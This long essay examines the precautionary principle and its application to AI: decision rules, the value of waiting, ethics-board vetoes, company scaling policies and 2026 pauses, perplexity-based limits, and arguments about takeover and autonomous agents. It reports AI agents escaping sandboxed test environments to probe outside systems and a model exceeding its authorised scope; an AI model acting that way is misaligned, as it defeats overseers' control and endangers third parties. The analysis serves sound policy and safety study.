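Some philosophers have given up looking for a single rule. *There is no core to precaution* describes a handful of precautionary practices used in navigation and argues that together they fit people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. Martin Peterson raised a mathematical objection, arguing that the principle, when stated precisely, conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Rush Stewart (2025) extends this work to cases where people can't give precise probabilities or compare the outcomes on one scale, which is where precaution's defenders have thought it most useful. This result is more awkward for people who want an exact formula than for those who treat precaution as one consideration among several.

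### Fitting the precaution to the threat

Steel keeps the principle but lets people adjust all three legs of the tripod. The versions share a commitment to proportionality, which means that the force of a precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He makes this more precise with two requirements. Consistency means that a version of the principle can't justify a precaution that it would also count against. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

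To see how this answers Sunstein, suppose the company's agent would also help prevent pandemics, so that never building it carries a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule against any option that might end in catastrophe forbids all three choices. The rule therefore fails the test of consistency, and the board has to drop it.

The board could instead forbid any option with more than a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe. This limit rules out building now but allows reviewing first or never building. Of those two, the board should review first, because that gives up 20 while never building gives up 150. If the board set the limit at 0.2 per cent, only never building would be allowed.

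Steel's requirements therefore remove the paralysis, but they don't determine where to set the limit. Both limits are consistent, and they lead to opposite decisions about whether to build. Someone who already dislikes the agent could choose the stricter one for that reason, so a board should set its limit before it learns the estimated risk. Steel also rejects any version of the principle that lets scientific uncertainty delay action indefinitely, which would rule out a limit that applied only once scientists agreed on the exact risk.

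### Keeping an irreversible choice open

So far the board has treated its decision as final, but often it can wait. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that waiting has a value of its own. They considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. A developer who waits can still build next year, but nobody can restore the land after building on it. If people may learn more about what the land is worth, waiting lets them use what they learn. This is a reason to wait even for someone who decides purely by expected value and isn't averse to risk.

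Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download, which it can't undo. Publishing has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 60, so publishing now is worth 20 on average. Waiting a year would lose 10 in benefits but reveal which result to expect. The company would then publish only if it expected the gain, so waiting would be worth half of 100, minus 10, or 40. That is more than 20, so the company should wait. If it learned nothing in that year, waiting would be worth only 10, so the chance to learn is worth 30.

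This gives much of what people want from precaution without any rule about worst cases. It also explains why a moratorium can be better than either building the technology or banning it permanently, since a permanent ban eliminates the chance of a gain of 100.

The argument for waiting depends on where the information comes from. Michael Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. AI companies often say that they can learn how to make powerful models safe only by building them. If that is true, a company that waits may know no more a year later. But this is a better argument for building a model in a secure laboratory than for releasing it, because the company can learn from building the model while putting off its release, which can't be reversed.

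Waiting can also do irreversible harm. A patient who dies during the delay gains nothing from what the company learns.

### The case for going ahead

That patient's case is the best introduction to the proactionary principle, which Max More proposed in the mid-2000s as an alternative to precaution. More, a philosopher, helped found modern transhumanism, a movement that advocates using technology to overcome human biological limits. He wanted society to protect the freedom to innovate, and to weigh the harm from restricting a technology as carefully as the harm from the technology itself.

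Regulators who want to avoid blame have a reason to delay drugs too long. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified, and their families can complain to the regulator, but the people whom a delayed drug would have saved usually never find out, so nobody complains on their behalf. Sunstein makes a similar point about genetically modified crops, which might provide cheaper and healthier food for poor countries. Asking those who want a restriction to justify it would help correct this bias.

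More also argues that people learn mainly by trying things. The early makers of aeroplanes and vaccines couldn't have proved that their work was safe, and much of what we now know about making both safe comes from using them. A society that waited for such proof would lose the inventions and that knowledge.

More's argument is a good one for most technologies. Much of it is also compatible with Steel's view, because both writers want responses in proportion to the threat and want people to count the harm that precautions do. They differ mainly over who should have to justify themselves when the evidence is poor. But learning by trying, like Collingridge's remedy, only works if people survive their mistakes, so More's principle is weakest for a catastrophe that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

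Some of his allies go further. Robbins quotes a 2023 manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen claims that any slowing of AI will lead to preventable deaths, and that such deaths are a form of murder. Andreessen makes the mistake Sunstein found in strong precaution, but in the opposite direction. Building AI may also cause deaths, so if every avoidable death were murder, going ahead could be murder too.

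### Precaution and advanced AI

Robbins calls the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence a modern version of the precautionary principle. The statement is close to the prohibitory version in the table because it calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely. This puts the burden of proof on the technology's supporters.

Hopster notes in an article on climate uncertainty that philosophers who defend precaution generally agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility. Robbins cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These opinions are poor evidence of the true probability because they concern something that has never happened, but they do make it hard to dismiss the threat as fantasy.

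In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein asks whether the worst-case rule should apply to AI. He starts from the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10 per cent or 60 per cent. If he is right, the first of Gardiner's conditions holds, and a board can't complete the expected-value calculation.

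The condition that we care little about the gains is much harder to meet. Sunstein says that removing AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The best cases "may promise miracles", and a rule based only on the worst cases leaves them out. A society that followed the rule might also spend so much on every catastrophe it could imagine that it had nothing left for dangers that are less dreadful but almost certain.

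He also thinks complete ignorance is rare, and that a rough range is sometimes enough. In the company's case, building now is better than never building as long as the chance of catastrophe is below about 1.5 per cent. If experts could say only that the chance was between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the board would still know that building now was better than never building. A range of 0.1 to 5 per cent wouldn't settle the matter. Published estimates of the risk from AI differ by much more than that.

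Where a range doesn't help, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He ends up fairly close to precaution. If nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if some turn out to be unnecessary. This supports demanding tests and limits on the most dangerous systems. It supports permanent relinquishment less strongly, because relinquishment gives up all the gains, and his argument for the worst-case rule works best when the gains are small.

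In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, gives a reason to accept more risk. He compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. Everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine, which a successful superintelligence might provide. For those people, even a high chance of disaster could be worth accepting, although Bostrom also sees a case for a short pause before full deployment.

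Bostrom deliberately considers only the interests of people who already exist. But extinction would also prevent every later generation from living. Someone who counts those lives can accept his method and still reach the opposite conclusion, just as Ben votes against the agent once he puts the harm of a catastrophe at 100,000.

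## Giving the review the power to stop the work

Suppose a company's board sets a limit on acceptable risk, and its reviewers find that a proposed agent exceeds it. The company can continue the work anyway unless the reviewers have the power to veto it.

Many real arrangements fall between advice and a veto. Reviewers have less power if the builder appoints them, because it can choose friendly ones and replace any who turn out otherwise. They also have less power if the builder can limit what they see, because they can't object to a plan that nobody has shown them. Their power also depends on what happens by default once they object. Their objection is only advice if the work continues until the builder decides to stop it, but it is much closer to a veto if the work halts until they are satisfied, as with the stage gate for the SPICE balloon.

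The builder usually bears the cost of stopping, so it may reject good advice even when it believes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping would cost a company 50, and that going ahead would do expected harm of 100, including 10 to the company itself. Stopping would leave everyone together better off by 50, but the company worse off by 40. One remedy is to give the veto to somebody who counts the whole 100. Another is to stop the company's rivals at the same time, so that they can't take its customers. If that reduced the cost of stopping from 50 to 5, the company would stop out of self-interest.

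### Axon's ethics board

Axon, an American company, makes Taser stun guns and many of the body cameras police wear. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts on technology, policing and civil liberties. Axon chose the members, and they could only advise.

In its first report, in June 2019, the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras. It considered the technology too unreliable to justify this use, and wanted it first to be far more accurate, and equally accurate across races and sexes. Axon agreed not to sell face matching on its cameras for the time being, though it would continue its research. The advice was fairly easy to follow, because Axon had no such product to withdraw and could change its mind later.

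In spring 2022 the board considered Axon's proposal for a small pilot of a drone carrying a Taser, which police would use only where it might save an officer from having to fire a gun. The members voted 8–4 against even this limited pilot, according to their account in AI News.

A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much larger plan than the one the board had rejected. Axon would place Taser drones at likely targets for mass shootings, including schools, and surround those places with cameras streaming live video. Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, told The Markup (2023) that he "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without first consulting the board, a step its operating principles required.

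Nine of the 12 members resigned on 6 June. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they said they had joined believing they could influence the company, and had done so for a time. Many of them thought Axon was "trading on the tragedy" of Uvalde and an earlier shooting in Buffalo, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Smith rejected this and said the public needed to hear the idea when discussing school safety. That is a fair defence of publishing an idea, but it doesn't explain why he bypassed the people he had appointed to discuss such ideas with him.

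Axon paused the project around the time of the resignations. Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports that Axon described the announcement as an attempt to start a conversation.

The board's vote had not stopped or delayed Axon, which went on to announce something bigger. The resignations probably had more effect, though they are hard to separate from the public outcry. EFF (2022), a digital rights group, thanked people who had objected on social media and called the plan thwarted "for now". It also credited the board, but it had a reason to, since one of its lawyers was among those who resigned. Members can resign only once, and resigning works only if the public is paying attention and the company cares what the public thinks.

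Axon then created a new advisory council, and in 2023 it bought a company that makes military drones, as The Markup reported. It doesn't appear to have put a Taser drone on sale. It's safer to say the project was delayed than stopped, since Axon called the halt a pause and stayed in the drone business.

The 2019 advice on face recognition also led to a delay. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watch list of about 7,000 people, the Associated Press reported. Up to 50 officers took part, but they didn't see the matches on patrol, and staff checked the results later. Smith called the trial early research rather than a product launch. Friedman objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or outside vetting.

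Face recognition had improved over about six and a half years, so Axon could argue that it now met the board's conditions. But most of the people who set those conditions had left, and Axon could decide for itself whether it had met them.

Google's outside council on AI ethics had almost no time to give advice, because Google announced it on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it on 4 April, after employees protested against one of its members.

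### Promising to stop at a threshold

Some AI companies have tried to commit themselves in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for stronger safeguards as its models gained more dangerous abilities. If testers found, for example, that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, Anthropic would not release it until suitable protections were in place.

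The policy faced its first serious test in May 2025. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give novices this kind of help, so it released the model with stronger security and extra systems to detect and refuse dangerous requests. The threshold changed the design but didn't stop the release. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company had tried to prepare early because it didn't want to affect its customers. A credible threat to withhold a product can therefore be useful even if the company never carries it out, because it gives staff a reason to finish the safeguards on time.

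But Anthropic judged its own compliance, could change the policy whenever it liked, and faced no outside penalty for breaking it. It had already changed one promise. In the 2023 version, it promised to define the danger level ASL-4 before it reached the level below, ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without doing everything it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its current policy did include thresholds for ASL-4. The policy did not include the detailed tests for early warning signs that Anthropic had originally said it would develop.

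In February 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change when it rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy instead relies on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety.

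A reasonable argument for the change is that displacement could undo a pause Anthropic made alone. But the exception makes the promise weakest in a close race, when companies are under the most pressure to take risks. The leading American companies are so close together that the promise may seldom apply, depending on what counts as a significant lead.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused work more than once that year, after incidents in which its agents escaped the limits of their test environments and attacked or probed outside computer systems. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

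Later in September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Testers found the problem before customers could use the model, which was partly due to foresight, but they had also just had several lessons in what to look for.

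OpenAI shelved one model but continued developing the technology through its successors. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a chart OpenAI published in November that includes GPT-6.2 and a further internal model.

Anthropic's delay was more clearly a matter of foresight, since Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. The company postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and said it would wait longer if it was still dissatisfied with its progress on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

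The company used some of the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but it suggests that even a company with a reputation for caution had a lot of checking left to do.

The delay came before anything had gone wrong with the next model, but earlier accidents with other models influenced the decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had called in September for companies to slow down, partly because AI was advancing much faster. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that his other reason was an incident involving OpenAI's agents, and that he acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic.

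Anthropic also adopted a waiting period meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. This precaution, too, was taken before an accident. In the same essay, Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but says even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work immediately on its successor.

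How much a fixed wait slows progress depends on how quickly the models are improving. If each generation takes 120 days to build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 134 days and slow progress by at most about 10 per cent. A wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 33 to 43 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait. If AI eventually made building almost instant, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow about four to six. A fixed wait therefore matters more as development gets faster, but 14 days is a very loose limit.

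### Two statements on 30 November

The leaders of both companies published statements on the same day about when they would stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole. In a post on OpenAI's website, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose two principles for standards that AI companies would share.

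| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping altogether | "Infeasible and undesirable", but Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely | OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future |
| Limits on development | Safety requirements for further advances, and a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a new model helps build its successors | Limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which could change as safety improves; no figure for the first |
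| Who would enforce them | The government, with power to block training, internal use and release | Nobody named |

Amodei thinks stopping AI development would be undesirable because of AI's benefits, because authoritarian states might build it first, and because he believes companies can build it safely. His promise to stop depends on that last belief. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he holds it, or why Anthropic would notice if it were false. Zvi also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company, since that would remove the worry about authoritarian states.

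Altman and Brockman's promise is also conditional, although the word "never" makes it sound stronger. For it to apply, someone at OpenAI would have to decide that a particular project surrendered human control. They write in the same post that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

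Their second principle puts the burden of proof on the builder. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and wait if it couldn't. A veto needs this default. But with no number to define the threshold and no one to enforce it, a company could dispute whether it had reached the threshold and then approve its own safeguards.

Amodei's proposed law would come much closer to a real veto. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block one that posed an unacceptable risk. It could do so before training or internal use, which matters because a model can be dangerous before it reaches customers. He also wants to keep existing liability law, so that a company that fails to take reasonable care pays for the harm it causes, although no company could pay for a catastrophe.

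A legal veto still depends on the quality of the tests. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine how dangerous a future model might be. They warn in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval". This is a serious objection to treating a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker one to the power to block, since even an imperfect test may catch some dangerous models that a company would otherwise release.

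### Putting a number on the limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure the limits the week before, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over all the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score is better, and a perfect predictor would score 0.

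GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that scored about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the scores use natural logarithms, the geometric mean probability given to the right token rose from about 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 per cent for the recent model. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, equivalent to a probability of about 50 per cent, but doesn't know what they will be.

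He proposes that developers agree not to exceed a certain level of general ability, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One such milestone might be a successor to the monitors that now check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Reviewers could then stop the work without predicting a particular harm. They would only need to agree that models above that level were too hard to monitor, so this limit would require less foresight than a test for each danger.

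Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a trigger, and Pachocki lists several. Companies train and test on different data, and letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without improving its score. Zvi notes that on OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, although it could do far more. A limit just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress.

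A limit on perplexity alone would also encourage companies to look for improvements that perplexity doesn't measure. Outsiders would struggle to check OpenAI's figures because the test text is OpenAI's internal code. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no initial limit or date, and that Microsoft's AI chief said different companies' scores were not directly comparable. The measure could still help as one of several, and publishing the scores gives outsiders some warning of how fast OpenAI is moving.

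### Whose interests a delay serves

Critics suspect that the companies' proposals are self-serving. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, argues that Amodei wants regulation carried out by organisations with close ties to Anthropic, its investors and the movement it came from. The article goes too far in saying that this circle in some way directly controls all of these organisations. But people who study AI safety often know one another and share funders, so it is reasonable to ask who would choose the evaluators.

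Anthropic had offered a partial answer in its policy proposals of June 2026. The Decoder reports that developers would have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a rating and assignment system would stop them from shopping for the most lenient one. This would deal with direct payments, though perhaps not with friendships or a shared source of funds. More immediately, Zvi says the evaluators already working inside the companies haven't received the full employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

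Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November and closed at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The week before, they had fallen below their initial price of $83. One day of trading isn't enough to show that the announcement caused the rise. If it did, investors may have thought that six weeks would cost little, that better security was worth the wait, or that new laws would slow Anthropic's rivals.

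The companies reply that stopping hurts their competitive position. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week halt to all its progress would erase nearly half its lead. Altman and Brockman say the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's scores shows competitors where it stands.

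These sacrifices are probably real, since both companies depend on having better models than their rivals. But a company could still be acting out of self-interest if it gives up six weeks to gain a reputation or a favourable law. The companies' motives matter less if somebody else can order the stop. For now the decision is theirs, and the only evidence comes from pauses of a few weeks, so nobody knows whether either company would accept a pause long enough to make it fall behind its rivals.

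Others think Amodei's proposals are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in them would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Progressive politicians want Congress to ban superintelligence. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, liked much of the essay but said that Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft from October. He said the draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic harm.

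If Bullock is right, Anthropic supported a much narrower veto in October than Amodei recommended in November. Amodei has since said that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes to test this by writing a strong bill based on the essay and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

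## Judging whether a technology should not be built at all

A reviewer with a veto can block a project until its design improves, or end it permanently. People who want to end a project permanently usually give one of four reasons: machines should not do the task, people could permanently lose control of the technology, each increase in its autonomy adds risk, or it could suffer. A reviewer who knows the premises of each argument can work out which fact or design change would defeat the argument.

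### Tasks that machines should not do

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped such programs would one day treat patients. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do any job that depends on respect, understanding or love between people, such as a psychotherapist's or a judge's, even if they could.

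Weizenbaum's argument depends on the premises that in some jobs, part of what a person provides is the attention of another human being, and that a machine can only imitate this attention because it has not lived a human life. His objection would therefore apply even to a program that made no mistakes.

His argument can still be weakened by evidence that a program gets better results than people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human judges wrongly jail 5 of every 100 defendants and a program would wrongly jail 2. Keeping the judges would then send 3 more innocent people to jail for every 100 defendants. The argument is also weak when no person is available, as when someone who can't afford a therapist has to choose between a program and no help at all.

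The objection is strongest for tasks that mean little unless a particular person does them. An agent can draft an apology, but if it also decides to apologise and sends the message, the injured person has not really received an apology. The obvious design change is to let the agent prepare the work and leave the decision to a person. This meets the objection in many cases, if the person really decides.

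The philosophers of technology Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins raised a related objection to machines that reason about right and wrong. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they examined the reasons researchers give for building such machines, including that they are inevitable, would prevent harm and might reason about morality better than people do. They found none convincing. They argued that a machine can work where lives are at stake without making moral decisions, and that engineers can often prevent harm simply by making the machine safe. They proposed a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while research continued.

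Their argument would fail for a task that nobody could make safe in advance and that left no time to ask a person. General-purpose agents may face more of these tasks than single-purpose machines because they encounter conflicts between people's interests that no designer anticipated. But for much of their work, agents have time to stop and ask.

### Losing control for good

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave the classic argument against gambling with humanity's future in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979. He argued that nobody may risk humanity's existence to improve its condition, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He did accept that people may gamble with their own lives, and that a statesman may risk a nation to save it from something worse.

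Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, raised a similar worry about particular technologies in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics more than nuclear weapons, because their products might copy themselves and because small groups might make them without rare materials or large factories. He recommended relinquishment, including limits on the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

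Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the most extreme version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Their colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others explain part of the reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A modern AI's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that developers write line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more, and nobody can read those numbers well enough to give the system a chosen goal. They add that the hardest problems are likely to appear only once a system is so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

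Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. An AI far more capable than people could take control from them if its goals conflicted with theirs.
2. Developers cannot ensure that its goals won't conflict, and testing weaker systems won't settle the matter.
3. People could not reverse the result.
4. Nobody is entitled to take such a risk with everyone's future for the sake of a gain.

Those who think developers can build superintelligence safely reject the second premise. A reliable way to choose a system's goals and check them before the system became dangerous would refute the premise, but confidence that somebody will find one does not. Developers could also avoid the problem by building AI tools for specific jobs, such as finding drugs, which could not take control from anyone.

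Others doubt that the threat is realistic. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses challenges to the leading arguments for existential risk from AI, and notes that if these challenges succeed, poverty, global health and climate change may deserve relatively more attention. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning of people who argue about AI risk, found five speakers who thought that known threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens should come first. Though this is a good reason to spend money on those threats, it is a poor reason to build superintelligence, since refusing to build it would take nothing away from work on pandemics.

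Green's *Ethics Is More Important than Technology* gives the fourth premise in its strongest form, that no finite benefit can justify risking an infinite loss. Sunstein's objection to strong precaution applies to this rule. AI might prevent an extinction from some other cause, so the rule would forbid refusing to build AI as well as building it. Jonas's version avoids this problem because he allowed people to take a great risk to escape a greater evil.

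Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks that people now alive are already facing such an evil, since about 170,000 of them die every day. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it lengthens the average life whenever

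(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds if x is below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, but people could also wait. If people have an average of 40 years left, about 2.5 per cent of them die each year, so a year's delay would deprive roughly that share of their chance of the longer life. With a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe now, waiting another year is worthwhile if safety research cuts the risk by more than about 2 percentage points (2.5 per cent of the 80 per cent chance of success). In Bostrom's fuller models, the best delay is usually less than ten years. Never launching is the best choice in those models only if the initial risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares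 believe about present methods.

Waiting is riskier for a laboratory that already has a dangerous model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the risk that remains while such a laboratory pauses with the later risk that an extra month of research would remove. A company that never built the model has nothing to guard in the meantime, which is a reason to decide against building such a model at the outset instead of halting later.

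Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and says nothing about consent. Haggstrom would settle for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, since requiring everyone's would amount to a ban. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like a 95 per cent risk of death in return for a very long life. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a defender, apparently Bostrom, concedes that considering only people now alive is not his all-things-considered view, but says it may be part of a more plausible one.

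Jonas could accept all of Bostrom's figures and still refuse the gamble. He wanted to protect humanity as a whole, which ageing doesn't threaten because children replace the people who die.

His argument doesn't quite lead to "never", though. According to Bostrom, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. If somebody solved the problem of control, their reason for refusing to build it would disappear.

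### Handing over control one step at a time

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the more control a user gives an agent, the more risk people face. Their argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They divide agents into five levels, which the table applies to the agent that negotiates rents for landlords.

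| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | It drafts a letter, and a person reads and sends it |
| Router | Which path the program takes | It sorts tenants' messages into rent and repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool the program uses, and with what details | It picks the form for a new offer and fills in the rent |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, and when to stop | It bargains with a tenant until they agree or it gives up |
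| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | It writes itself a program to find out what else the tenant owes |

Mitchell and colleagues considered 14 things people value in such systems, including privacy, accuracy and efficiency. They judged that risks grow with autonomy for nine of these. For the other five, which include efficiency and fairness, more autonomy can bring both benefits and risks.

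One reason is that errors build up over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. If a person checks every step and catches nine errors in ten, that rises to about 90 per cent. But an agent that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would do equally well with nobody checking, so this reason could cease to apply as agents become more accurate.

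Mitchell and colleagues conclude that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, the highest of their five levels of autonomy. Their main reason is that an agent that writes and runs its own code may find ways around its developers' limits that the developers never foresaw. At the four lower levels, developers control the code that an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can get a better balance of risks and benefits from agents that leave them some control.

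"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" relies on a review of products and published work, along with its own reasoning, and doesn't count accidents at each level of autonomy. It finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which is hard to reconcile with its view that an agent becomes more helpful as it needs less guidance. It cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles and people discovered the mistake. But human control isn't always safer, as people also cause most road accidents.

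A bigger problem is that the paper defines full autonomy in two ways. Its scale puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, but in its introduction the agent must also do so "beyond predefined constraints". A programming assistant that tests its own code in a sealed environment is fully autonomous by the first definition but not by the second. The second makes more sense, but it makes an agent's level depend on whether the environment stays sealed, and some of OpenAI's agents got out of their sealed environments in 2026.

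Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, set a different limit. On their scale, an agent at the lowest level pursues objectives that people give it, one at the middle level adapts to its surroundings, and one at the top level develops its own objectives. They oppose the top level when no responsible human oversees it. An agent that wrote its own code only to carry out the landlord's orders could therefore break Mitchell and colleagues' rule without breaking this one. Adewumi and colleagues also reject any time limit on their prohibition, because some of their reasons for it would always apply.

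Despite the titles of their papers, both groups object to how people build agents rather than to building them at all, because builders can satisfy both by keeping a person in charge. Mitchell and colleagues accept developing AI with general human-level abilities, as long as people always keep some control over it. But the person in charge needs time to use that control, and someone who has to approve 1,000 actions an hour has 3.6 seconds for each.

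### A being that could suffer

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger is more concerned with what people might do to an artificial agent than with what it might do to them. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), he calls for a global moratorium until 2050 on synthetic phenomenology, the creation of artificial consciousness. He had made a version of this proposal in *Should we fear* (2018).

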